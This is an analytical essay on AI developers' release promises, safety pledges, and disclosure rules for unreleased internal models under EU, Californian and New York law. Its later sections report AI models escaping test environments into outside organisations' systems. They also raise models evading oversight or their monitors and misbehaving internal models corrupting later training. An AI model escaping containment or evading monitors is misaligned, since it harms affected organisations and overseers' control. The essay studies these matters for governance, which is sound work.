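If Anthropic had released a weak 3.5 Opus to keep its word, customers would have got an expensive model that hardly beat Sonnet, and Anthropic would have tied up chips serving it. If a finished model turns out to be dangerous, it would be wrong to release it just because it had been announced. Customers know that software plans change, so they probably assume a promised release depends on the product being fit to sell.

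Blame can also discourage openness. In *The Roadmap Pitfall*, the software engineer uzyn advises companies not to publish roadmaps, since customers pay for what a company sells now and only investors pay for its future. A developer that is blamed for every changed plan has good reason to follow this advice. Outsiders, including the researchers and governments who try to prepare for new models, would then know less about which ones are coming.

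These arguments are good reasons to forgive a cancellation, but they don't excuse hiding it. Anthropic could have added a line about 3.5 Opus to its launch post, but it only deleted the model from its documentation. Punishing an announced cancellation discourages openness, but the argument from openness supports the complaint here, because objecting to a silent deletion encourages developers to disclose cancellations.

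How much people relied on the announcement also matters. *8 reasons all is not well in GenAI land* (Buntz, 2025) describes how Google silently replaced one version of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model with a newer one. Developers who had built products on the old version complained that the new one reasoned worse, and some asked for a way to return to the old one. Hardly anyone can have relied on Claude 3.5 Opus that much, because nobody had used it.

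On this view, OpenAI did nothing wrong in cancelling o3 or bringing it back, since Altman announced both decisions and customers lost little. Anthropic was slightly at fault for its silence about 3.5 Opus. Meta was more at fault over Behemoth, because teams that chose Llama partly for its largest model had made a commitment that was hard to reverse, and Meta never told them to stop waiting. Each of Musk's missed dates for Grok 5 is excusable by itself, but it is harder to excuse his giving new dates just as confidently after several misses.

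### OpenAI's computing pledge

Few people lose much when a chatbot is late. Safety pledges matter more, and some people suspect that a company careless about release dates will be careless about these pledges too.

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team for "superalignment", research on how to control AI systems much more capable than people. Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike led it. OpenAI promised to dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over four years, and researchers may have joined the team because of that promise.

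The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because "to date" based the 20% on OpenAI's computing power as of July 2023. If that computing power later grew tenfold, the pledge would cover only 2% of the new total. The pledge was also vaguer than it sounded, because OpenAI did not say how it would count the 20% or whether the team would get an equal share each year.

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed people, that the team had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests for chips.

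Altman replied in August 2024 that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the whole company. This is a different pledge, because company-wide safety efforts can include testing products before launch, which OpenAI would have had to do anyway. OpenAI seems never to have published figures that would let anyone check either pledge.

The four years run until July 2027, so the deadline has not passed. But the team whose work OpenAI described in 2023 no longer exists, and most people who heard the pledge would probably say OpenAI broke it.

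### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, setting out which risks it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. Outsiders can easily check whether a company published its framework on time, but they can test its standing policy on development and deployment only when a dangerous model comes along.

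The Midas Project, a watchdog organisation, runs a public tracker that grades the signatories. METR keeps a list of published frameworks, and in 2025 it counted 12 of the 20 signatories (60%). The other eight had not published a framework, which was the easiest commitment to meet.

xAI published a draft in time for the Paris summit. The draft applied only to future models that xAI was not yet developing, and xAI said it would produce a revised version within three months. It missed that date as well and published a final framework in August 2025.

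Google met the deadline but got into an argument about what counts as a release. In March 2025 it let the public use Gemini 2.5 Pro without publishing a model card (a short report on a model's abilities and tests), and a Google executive explained that the release was "experimental". The card followed about three weeks later. Dozens of British politicians later signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was meeting them. Google's label made little difference to the risk, because people outside the company were using the model during those three weeks, so safety pledges need to define "release" just as forecasting questions do.

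### Changes to the safety frameworks

A developer can also comply with its policy by changing it. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, its rules on severe risks, allowing it to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protection. In the same clause, OpenAI promises to check that the risks have changed, announce any adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

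Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pausing training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. Version 3.0, from early 2026, is more conditional. The blogger eido-askayo (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* that Anthropic now says some future safeguards may be difficult or impossible unless the whole industry acts together. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the same position in the document Anthropic wrote for investors before selling shares. Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but will not slow development of leading models by itself.

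Anthropic argues that a careful developer who stops alone leaves the lead to less careful ones. The argument is serious, but it applied equally in 2023, when Anthropic made the pledge and had the same kinds of rivals. Perhaps Anthropic hoped then that other companies or governments would follow, and has since lost that hope. If so, its reason for changing the policy is understandable, but people who trusted the company because of the old policy still have less protection than they thought.

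A developer does not break a standing policy by announcing a revision in advance. But the public wants such a policy to hold when following it becomes burdensome, and loosening it as that time approaches removes most of its value. Developers also sometimes do more than their policies require, as Anthropic did when it restricted Mythos Preview.

### Whether missed product dates predict broken safety pledges

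For four developers, one can compare the product promises counted earlier with the one safety promise that had a common deadline.

| Developer | Dated promises about models kept | Safety framework due by February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3 of 3 | Published in December 2023 |
| Anthropic | 1 of 3 | Published in September 2023 |
| Meta | 0 of 1 | Published a week before the summit |
| xAI | 1 of 4 | Draft on time, final version in August 2025 |

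xAI was late with both, which fits the suspicion. But Meta and Anthropic had poor records on models and published their frameworks on time, while OpenAI kept all its product dates and then fell out with its own safety researchers over computing power. Four companies are far too few for a correlation, and these four hardly suggest one.

There is no strong reason to expect a developer's record on product dates to predict whether it will keep its safety pledges. Developers mostly miss product dates because training is unpredictable, but they abandon safety pledges because keeping them would mean losing money or falling behind rivals. A developer that takes its safety policy seriously will also sometimes have to delay a model, so keeping a pledge can mean missing a date. How a company handled earlier pledges that hurt its business is better evidence of whether it will keep another one. Publishing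 a safety framework required little sacrifice, so even a perfect record on that deadline is weak evidence that a company will keep a harder pledge.

### What Apple's Siri case means for customers

The questions so far have been about fairness rather than law. No court seems to have ruled on an AI developer's failure to release a promised model, and the closest documented case involves a telephone.

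Apple showed a more personal version of its voice assistant, Siri, at its developer conference in June 2024 and advertised it when the iPhone 16 went on sale that September. MacRumors' *Apple to Pay $250 Million to Settle Class Action* (2026) reports that Apple delayed the features in March 2025 and withdrew the advertisements after they had run for months. Apple then said it expected to start releasing the features "in the coming year".

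In April 2025 the National Advertising Division, the advertising industry's own body for checking the accuracy of American advertisements, recommended that Apple change or drop claims that its AI features were "available now". It found that Apple had not made clear enough which features were still to come. Apple disagreed with part of the decision but agreed to follow it. The division can't fine anyone, so it mainly corrects future advertising and does nothing for people who have already bought a phone.

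Those buyers' first suit, filed in San Jose that March, accused Apple of false advertising and unfair competition, according to Axios' *Apple sued for false advertising over Apple Intelligence* (2025). The buyers did not have to show that Apple had promised them anything personally. The Daily Record's *Apple settles lawsuit over late Siri AI features for $250M* (2026) reports that they argued Apple had misled them into paying more for their phones.

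Apple agreed to settle in December 2025 and will pay $250 million, under terms made public in May 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that people who bought any iPhone 16, or certain iPhone 15 models, between 10 June 2024 and 29 March 2025 could claim. They will receive $25 per device, or up to $95 if few people claim, according to the 9to5Mac story in Daring Fireball's *Apple Settles Class Action Lawsuit Over AI Features* (2026). The $25 payment is about 3% of the standard iPhone 16's $799 launch price. Apple admitted no wrongdoing and maintained that it had "acted in good faith".

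Apple settled, so no court decided whether the advertisements were unlawful (The Next Web, 2026), and the case sets no precedent. It does show that a company may choose to pay $250 million rather than defend an advertisement for features that do not exist yet.

The buyers' argument depended on their having bought a phone partly because of an advertised feature, a purchase they could not cheaply undo. A customer waiting for Claude 3.5 Opus in 2024 had bought nothing because of it and could stop paying for Claude at any time. Behemoth was going to be free. Among the announcements discussed so far, Musk's promise of Grok 3.5 to subscribers within a week is the closest to Apple's, because someone may have subscribed to get it. Even then, the loss would have been a month or two of fees. A developer would run a much greater risk if it sold annual contracts by advertising a model it had not finished.

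American courts can also enforce a company's promise outside a contract if the company should have expected people to rely on it, they did rely on it, and it would be unjust not to enforce it. A business that had rebuilt its software around a promised model might try this argument. But it would have to explain why it relied so heavily on a phrase like "later this year", and many developers reserve the right in their terms of service to change what they offer.

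### What the law allows companies to tell investors

Investors may have a stronger claim than customers, because a company's share price depends on its future products. In the United States, an investor who sues for securities fraud generally has to show that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement about something important, and that the investor relied on it and lost money as a result.

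Courts call a statement puffery when it is too vague to be false and no sensible investor would rely on it. A claim that a future model will be "amazing" is puffery. Musk's claim that Grok 5 would be the smartest AI in the world on every measure is harder to classify, because anyone can check it against existing measures.

A forward-looking statement is one about a company's future plans or results, such as a release date. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gives public companies a "safe harbour" for such statements, which protects them in private lawsuits. A company is safe if any one of these things is true:

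- It identified the statement as forward-looking and added meaningful warnings about what could go wrong.
- The statement was too unimportant to influence an investor.
- The investor cannot prove that the speaker actually knew it to be false.

The safe harbour does not cover statements about the present or statements made in connection with an initial public offering, the first sale of a company's shares to the public, when investors know least about the company. People who buy shares under a misleading registration statement can also sue without proving that the company meant to deceive them. But courts have long held that specific warnings can keep a forecast from misleading investors, and an honestly held opinion does not become a false statement just because events prove it wrong.

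Apple faces this kind of claim too, in a separate shareholder suit led by South Korea's National Pension Service. The shareholders argue that the Siri delays cost them billions when the share price fell, according to AppleInsider (2026). In February 2026 Apple asked the court to dismiss the suit, calling the allegation of fraud "a massive and unsupported leap". In an early version of the complaint, shareholders alleged that Apple had no working prototype when it demonstrated the features. They had good reason to focus on what existed at the time, because Apple could have defended a forecast much more easily.

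### What SpaceX and Anthropic have told investors about future models

Grok's developer and Anthropic both filed for initial public offerings in 2026, so they have had to describe their future models to investors without the safe harbour.

In a passage that Willison (2026) quoted in May, SpaceX wrote that Grok 5 "is currently being trained at COLOSSUS II". SpaceX would have been in serious trouble if this were untrue, so it is better evidence than anything Musk has posted about the model. But the statement describes only what the company was doing at the time, so SpaceX could have stopped training the next day without breaking a commitment.

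The filing is much vaguer about what comes next. *xAI burned $6.4B last year* quotes SpaceX as expecting its next generation of models to reach "multiple trillions of parameters", whereas Musk had publicly said 6 trillion. Auditors check a company's accounts, not its expectations for future models, although the article describes the target as now part of the "audited" record. The Securities and Exchange Commission had not checked it either, since the cover of SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the Commission has not passed judgment on the document's accuracy.

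In the same amendment, SpaceX lists the subjects of its forward-looking statements and gives dates for some of them. Starship is to start carrying payloads to orbit in 2026, and AI satellites could follow as early as 2028. For its frontier models, SpaceX lists only their "development, performance, and adoption", with no date. It adds that it may rapidly change its product focus and that it accepts no duty to update its statements unless the law requires it. An investor who read this carefully would have little reason to complain if Grok 5 came out late or not at all.

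Reuters' *Exclusive-SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026) found the company's warnings far more cautious than Musk's public predictions. Electrek (2026) noticed a similar gap over a planned chip factory. But SpaceX's filings are not always cautious. Electrek also reports that SpaceX expects Macrohard, a system of AI agents it is developing with Tesla, to "fundamentally transform how companies are structured and operate", and found no details to support this.

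Musk now also talks about Grok 5 on SpaceX's earnings calls. 凤凰网 reports that on the 4 August call he said he hoped training it on SpaceX's data would produce the world's best AI engineer. The safe harbour can cover remarks like this once the offering is over. Where it does, an investor suing over a missed date would have to prove that Musk knew the date was false when he gave it. His record of missed dates may help him, because investors can hardly say they took the latest one as certain.

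SpaceX has made such cases harder to bring. Under its bylaws, shareholders must sue individually or on the company's behalf, and may not join in a class action. They also give up the right to a jury for most disputes. SpaceX concedes that courts may refuse to enforce some of these rules, and that a small shareholder's costs could exceed what they recover. The iPhone buyers got their money through a class action, and $25 would have been too little to justify hiring a lawyer individually.

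In its S-1 filing, Anthropic wrote more about what future models might do than about when they will arrive. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counted about 94 pages of risks in a filing of roughly 300. One risk is that misbehaving models inside the company could introduce flaws into the training of later ones. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the company as expecting future models to have abilities that could meaningfully help people trying to build chemical or biological weapons. The quoted prediction does not name a model or give a date.

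Such warnings are hard to use as evidence. A company protects itself by listing anything that might go wrong, so a long list doesn't mean that any one item is likely. The company can also be too reassuring, even in a long list. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety, to sound like a normal business. Still, Anthropic wrote that it expects these abilities, which is a stronger claim than saying they might appear, and investors can sue it over the document.

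Forecasters should read securities filings mainly to learn what a company is doing now, such as which models it is training and where. They will probably learn more about release dates from launch posts and interviews, where executives say more because they face less risk.

### How to make roadmaps checkable

The law punishes some misleading announcements but does little to make roadmaps useful. Developers could do much of this themselves:

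| Practice | What outsiders could then check | What it costs the developer |
|---|---|---|
| A dated log of changes to the models page | When a model appeared, moved or vanished | Almost no work, but rivals and reporters can see every retreat |
| A notice when it cancels or replaces a model | Whether to stop waiting | Bad publicity, and perhaps a lower share price |
| Conditions stated in advance | Whether a cancellation was within the terms | A less exciting announcement |
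| A statement of what would count as delivery | Whether another model keeps the promise | Less freedom to rename or replace models |
| A stated probability for each date | How well the developer knows its own schedule | Embarrassment, and possible evidence in a lawsuit |

With a change log, Willison would not have had to piece together what happened to 3.5 Opus. Keeping one takes so little effort that a developer's refusal would be mildly suspicious. Cancellation notices carry more risk. Investors have punished announced delays in other industries, and a notice might also reveal to competitors that an approach has failed. A short notice without reasons would mostly avoid the second problem, and customers mainly need to know that the model is not coming.

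Companies already know how to state conditions, because securities law requires it. When Anthropic announced in 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft filing, it wrote that this gave it "the option to go public" and that the offering would depend on market conditions and other factors. It could have announced 3.5 Opus the same way, by saying that it planned to release the model in 2024 if it was clearly worth its price. Customers would have known what to expect, and Anthropic would have had no promise to break. But a developer could also add so many conditions that readers would learn nothing from the announcement.

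A stated probability prevents this, because outsiders can score it. One common method, the Brier score, takes the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the thing happened, 0 if it did not) and squares it. Lower scores are better. Suppose that Anthropic had given Haiku a 90% chance of arriving in 2024 and Opus a 60% chance. Haiku arrived and Opus did not, so the average score would have been

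((0.9 − 1)² + (0.6 − 0)²) / 2 = 0.185.

Anthropic's actual promise, read as 100% for both models, scores 0.5. Giving each model a 50% chance would have scored 0.25, which is better, and the invented probabilities would have scored somewhat better still. Two models are too few to judge a developer by, but a company that releases a dozen a year would soon have a meaningful record.

Developers will probably resist this practice most. A company that publishes a 60% estimate can expect customers to ask about the other 40%, and if its own staff privately thought 30%, investors could use their emails against it in a lawsuit. A developer could reduce that risk by giving ranges, or by having an outside group collect estimates from its staff and publish them only after the date has passed. Delayed publication wouldn't help customers plan, but it would show forecasters how reliable a developer's dates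 are.

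## What developers must disclose about models they never release

Developers usually publish a model's system card when they release the model. Outsiders learn most of what they know about a model's abilities and risks from this document, so a model that a company trains and uses internally but never sells may leave no public record. Anthropic, for example, never published a system card for Claude 3.5 Opus.

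Suppose a company spends January to June training a new flagship model. From July to September, its researchers use the flagship to write training data for a smaller model. In October, the company decides the flagship would cost too much to run, cancels it and stores the weights.

If the company had released the flagship, the system card would probably have included benchmark scores, results from tests for dangerous skills such as hacking, examples of bad behaviour and a description of the safeguards. Customers and independent testers could have checked some of this. After the cancellation, outsiders have only the company's earlier announcements and whatever reporters find out. They can't tell whether cost was the real reason, or whether the model misbehaved while researchers were using it.

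Laws in the EU, California and New York do make companies disclose some things about unreleased models, but mostly to officials and in confidence.

### When the EU's AI Act covers an internal model

The AI Act imposes duties on companies that place a general-purpose AI model on the EU market. Tech Policy Press noted that these duties began in 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only from August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models and fine a company up to 3% of its global turnover. According to The Next Web, the unit with these powers had 36 people.

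A code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, sets out the details for the most powerful models. Signatories give the AI Office a Safety and Security Framework, which describes in general terms how they handle risk. They must also submit a Model Report, with detailed test results, for each model they place on the market. If a model causes a serious incident, they must report it within 2 to 15 days, depending on its severity.

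People disagree about whether a company can place a model on the market just by using it internally. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, argues that it usually can:

1. The Act covers any AI system that a company supplies "for own use in the Union", so the system does not have to be on sale.
2. A model on its own has to be on the market. But the Act's preamble adds that a company places its model on the market when it builds the model into its own system and puts that system into service.
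3. Researchers can do little with a model until the company connects it to tools, code and computers, which makes it part of a system.
4. The Act therefore covers most models that companies use internally, as long as staff in the EU use them or their output.

The best argument against this is also in the preamble, which exempts a model that a company uses for "purely internal processes", if those processes are not essential to a product or service for other people and do not affect anyone's rights. Pistillo mentions this exemption only in a footnote. A company could argue that a research assistant is purely internal, and the Commission could reply that writing training data for a product is essential to the product. The Commission's reply seems stronger for the imaginary flagship, because the smaller model was going on sale.

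The Act has a separate exemption for models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research, a term it does not define. Pistillo borrows a distinction from the EU's chemicals law, in which scientific research means controlled experiments with less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product research can take place at the scale of a factory. A comparable AI project might be a model that researchers deliberately train to behave badly so that they can study it. A model that helps to build the next product would not qualify. (Pistillo concedes that scale is a doubtful test, since pure science can be enormous, as at CERN.)

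The Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. This exemption covers a finished model that nobody has yet put to use.

Under the EU AI Act, a provider must notify the Commission, even during training, within two weeks of learning that a model's training has passed or will pass 10²⁵ computing operations. The Act presumes that models trained with this much computation pose systemic risk. But a company could argue that it doesn't have to report a model it never places on the market, and the notice would contain little information about what the model can do.

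### Whether the Act reaches models that escape during testing

The Commission's first big test of these rules involves models that were not on sale. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) cites OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the breach. Anthropic reported that one of its models had got into the systems of three outside organisations during tests. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google disclosed a similar incident involving a Gemini model in September.

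OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office some documents. The office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said in October that the office was asking companies about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models.

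Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers such escapes. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that it "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). He thought it a stretch to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test. An unnamed Commission official agreed that the Commission would not police testing, but said that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market, which the official said had happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

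The wording of the Act supports Scannell, because the testing exemption has no exception for escapes. The Commission would have a better case if a company's staff were already using the model for ordinary work. On Pistillo's reading, that use would count as putting the model into service, and the testing exemption would no longer apply. OpenAI's internal research model might have been used this way, but outsiders do not know who was using it, for what, or whether any of its users were in Europe.

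The Commission may also argue that the incidents were failures to assess risk during internal research, a possibility that people familiar with the inquiry raised with Bloomberg, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). When the Act covers a powerful model, the provider's duty to assess risks extends back to the model's development. Oddly, a company could then have to answer for how it tested a model if it releases the model, but not if it cancels it after the same tests.

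By 6 December 2026 the Commission had not opened formal investigations or found that either company had broken the law. Bloomberg's sources expected it to open investigations that month or in January, but a Commission spokesperson said only that it was "currently assessing" the two companies' replies.

### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, enacted that December, both explicitly mention internal use. Their wording is very similar, and the New York law is due to take effect in January 2027. The duties below apply to large frontier developers, meaning companies that train the biggest models and have high revenues.

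Under both laws, a company "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to somebody else, and it must publish a transparency report before doing so. The cancelled flagship would never have needed one. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, list what the two laws require for internal use:

- The company publishes a framework explaining how it handles catastrophic risks from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.
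- It reviews its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively" inside the company.
- Every three months it sends regulators a confidential summary of its assessments of these risks.
- When it reports a critical safety incident, it says whether the incident involved internal use.

California gives a company 15 days to report such an incident, and New York gives it 72 hours. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

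California also protects employees who work on these risks and report concerns. The company must give them an anonymous way to report and update them every month on its investigation. New York's law has no such protection, but it makes large developers register before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. Officials will then know which companies to ask, though registration does not show which models a company has.

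Applied to the imaginary flagship, and assuming that New York's law is in force, the rules would produce roughly these disclosures:

| Event | The public | EU AI Office | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training passes the EU threshold | Nothing | Possibly a notice | Nothing about this model |
| Researchers use the flagship | The company's general framework | A Model Report if Pistillo's reading is right | A confidential risk summary, possibly without much on any one model |
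| The flagship causes a serious incident | Nothing automatic | An incident report, if the Act covers the model | An incident report |
| The company cancels the flagship | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| The smaller model goes on sale | Its system card, which may not mention the flagship | A Model Report on the smaller model | A public transparency report on the smaller model |

None of the three laws appears to require a company to tell anyone that it has cancelled a model.

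### Three gaps in the rules

In January 2026, Kwon and Casper compared these laws and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in September 2025. They found three gaps.

Neither state defines "extensively", so a company and a regulator could reasonably disagree about whether 20 researchers using the flagship model for three months counts as extensive use. The Senate bill would require developers to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, even for models they keep to themselves. But it defines deployment as release outside the company, so its ban on deploying models that break the rules wouldn't apply to a model kept inside the company.

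Kwon and Casper largely accept Pistillo's view that the EU Act covers most models in internal use. They also write that the AI Office will mainly receive the general framework for such models, because a Model Report is due only when a company places a model on the market. These positions are hard to reconcile, because if a company places a model on the market by using it internally, it should owe a Model Report as well.

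The second gap is that the rules require companies to assess a model at particular moments, while companies can change an internal model continuously. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and then trains further every day in February while giving it new tools. By March it may be considerably more capable, but the company may have judged each change too small to report. The EU code requires a new assessment after a material change, but the company decides which changes are material.

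The third gap is in what regulators can find out. Once a model is on sale, they can learn about it from users, researchers, journalists and competitors. If it stays internal, they can learn about it only from the company or a whistleblower. A regulator may have the power to demand a document but not know it exists. By contrast, American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site who can see monitoring data as it comes in.

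For a cancelled model, the lack of information is the most serious of the three problems, because clearer definitions would not help a regulator who had never heard of the model. Continuous change mostly stops being a problem once the company stops using the model.

Kwon and Casper suggest several remedies without endorsing any. Regulators could base duties on how a company uses a model, such as whether it relies on the model's work or gives it access to sensitive systems. This is well targeted but hard to check. Regulators could instead apply the duties once a company has used a set amount of computing power to run a model, which is easier to check but may not match the actual risk. They could also require continuous logs, or ask for the test data behind the quarterly summaries.

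### Regular reports on internal models

Charnock and colleagues published a more specific proposal in April 2026. They want developers to report regularly on the models they use for sensitive internal work. Their questions fall into four groups:

| Subject | Examples of what a developer would report |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | How the internal models relate to public ones, their scores on tests of AI research and programming, and their share of the company's internal computing |
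| Use | Which tasks they do, and whether they work without human steering for seconds, hours or days |
| Safeguards | How the company monitors them, and whether it has tried to fool its own monitors |
| Governance | Who may use them, which uses the company forbids, and how often it reviews its rules |

Companies may object to answering every question, so Charnock and colleagues pick four to start with. These cover which worrying behaviours the company watches for and how it would respond, how much internal models differ in capability from public ones, what safeguards are in place, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.

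Forecasters would benefit most from the comparison with public models. If a company had to report every few months that its internal models were, say, much better at hacking than anything on sale, outsiders would depend less on leaks and the results companies choose to publicise.

A developer could conveniently put these answers in the system card of its next model, but the card would probably leave out internal work unconnected with that model, and a developer that stopped releasing models would publish no card. Charnock and colleagues therefore prefer a separate report every 90 days, or sooner if the company's use of its models changes significantly. The public would get a summary of the report, while regulators or independent evaluators would get the sensitive details.

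### Models that are finished but unused

Most of these rules and proposals apply only if somebody uses the model, so they would not cover one that is merely stored, as Behemoth apparently was after Meta stopped testing it.

| Rule or proposal | What triggers it | Does it reach an idle model? |
|---|---|---|
| EU notice about computing power | Training | Possibly, if it applies to models that never go on sale |
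| Quarterly summaries in California and New York | Risk from internal use | No |
| Senate bill | Developing a sufficiently advanced system | Yes, if officials know to ask |
| Duties based on what a model does, from Kwon and Casper | Important work or sensitive access | No |
| Reports proposed by Charnock and colleagues | Sensitive internal work | No |
| System cards before internal deployment, from Stix and colleagues | Giving staff access or letting them use the model | Yes, if staff can open it |

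Stix and colleagues proposed in 2025 that companies write a system card before they make an advanced system available inside the company, and share the card with selected staff and government agencies. Counting access alone as deployment makes models like Behemoth awkward to classify, but access is a useful trigger for disclosure. It would still miss a model that the company closed off to its staff as soon as training ended.

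Only a disclosure duty that begins with training would reliably cover a model that is never released. In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 created such a duty by requiring companies to tell the government about very large training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

One can fairly argue that these safety laws should leave idle models alone, because a model that nobody runs can do little harm unless somebody steals it. Forecasters would like to know how many flagship models failed and why, but their curiosity is a weaker reason for a legal duty than a risk to the public. A short confidential notice that a very large model exists, and that the company is keeping its weights secure, would deal with most of the danger from theft.

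### Objections to wider disclosure

Developers' most obvious objection is that disclosure would give away trade secrets. A report could reveal a new training run long before launch, or show how a company divides its chips between research and customers. Charnock and colleagues add that rivals who learn of a large shift towards internal research may hurry to do the same. A failed model can be a trade secret too, because competitors could save hundreds of millions of dollars by not repeating the mistake.

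Confidential reporting to regulators would address much of the concern that disclosure exposes sensitive information to competitors. Banks, drug companies and nuclear plants already report this way. The concern is much stronger for public reports, although regulators can leak information or have it stolen. Companies could also publish some facts after a delay, or give rounded figures.

The security objection applies mainly to safeguards. If a company describes exactly how it monitors an internal model, an attacker or a model that finds the description could use it to evade the monitoring. Charnock and colleagues would let companies describe their general training methods publicly but share monitoring details only with trusted outsiders. Such outsiders can also improve security. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found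 several weaknesses Anthropic had not known about.

Reporting also takes work, and most experiments fail. A company that had to report on each one would waste a lot of researchers' time, and might avoid tests whose results it would have to explain. Charnock and colleagues expect most of the work to come at the start, when a company has to list its internal models for the first time. They also cite a proposal to make each report only as detailed as the change in risk since the previous one warrants, so a company with little to add could mostly confirm its last report. These are good answers for models in regular use. For failed experiments, it would be simpler to exclude everything below a high threshold of computing power. Few companies can afford many training runs as large as a flagship model's, so they would have few failures to report.

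It is also hard to define what counts as a model. During training, a company regularly saves checkpoints, which are snapshots of the model's weights. It may test some and discard others, or turn one into several versions for different jobs. According to the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which Pistillo quotes, Anthropic's staff used several snapshots of that model during the later stages of training. Requiring a separate report for each snapshot would produce many nearly identical reports, but a rule covering only final versions might never apply to a model the company abandoned halfway.

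Charnock and colleagues partly avoid this problem by asking about a company's internal use as a whole, on a fixed schedule. For an idle model, a regulator could count training runs instead of checkpoints, so the company would report once for the flagship, however many checkpoints it had saved. The company would still have to decide when further training counts as a new run, but a threshold for additional computing power would settle most cases.

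Another weakness of every proposal that relies on companies' own reports is that outsiders can't easily check them. California regulators will receive summaries, but the law gives them no independent way to verify what a company says about its models. Charnock and colleagues think companies have little incentive to mislead, because a false statement could hurt them later. That is probably true for serious accidents, which are likely to become known eventually. But people would be much less likely to notice if a company left out a disappointing model.

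### What developers disclosed voluntarily in 2026

Developers published more about internal models in 2026 than these laws required. The clearest example is Anthropic's full system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company did not plan to sell to the general public. OpenAI has described how it watches its internal coding agents for signs of misalignment, which teams deal with problems, and how employees can raise concerns.

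Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but not xAI, also gave an outside organization, METR, access to their most capable internal models for a joint assessment of the risks from internal use. METR published the assessment in May. According to Pistillo, METR found that the internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones. That lead is shorter than in most of the individual cases known from earlier years, and the evidence for it is better because METR had access to the models themselves.

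Companies also disclosed some embarrassing facts. OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face incident, and without it few people would know that an unreleased research model was involved. But the break-ins were at other organisations, which might have made them public anyway. The AI Office also had to ask OpenAI and Anthropic for more information than they had volunteered.

These disclosures mostly concern models that are unusually capable or have caused trouble outside the company. No developer seems to have published a system card for a model it dropped because of disappointing results. A company gains little by documenting the failure, and the people who could write the card have usually moved on to the next model.
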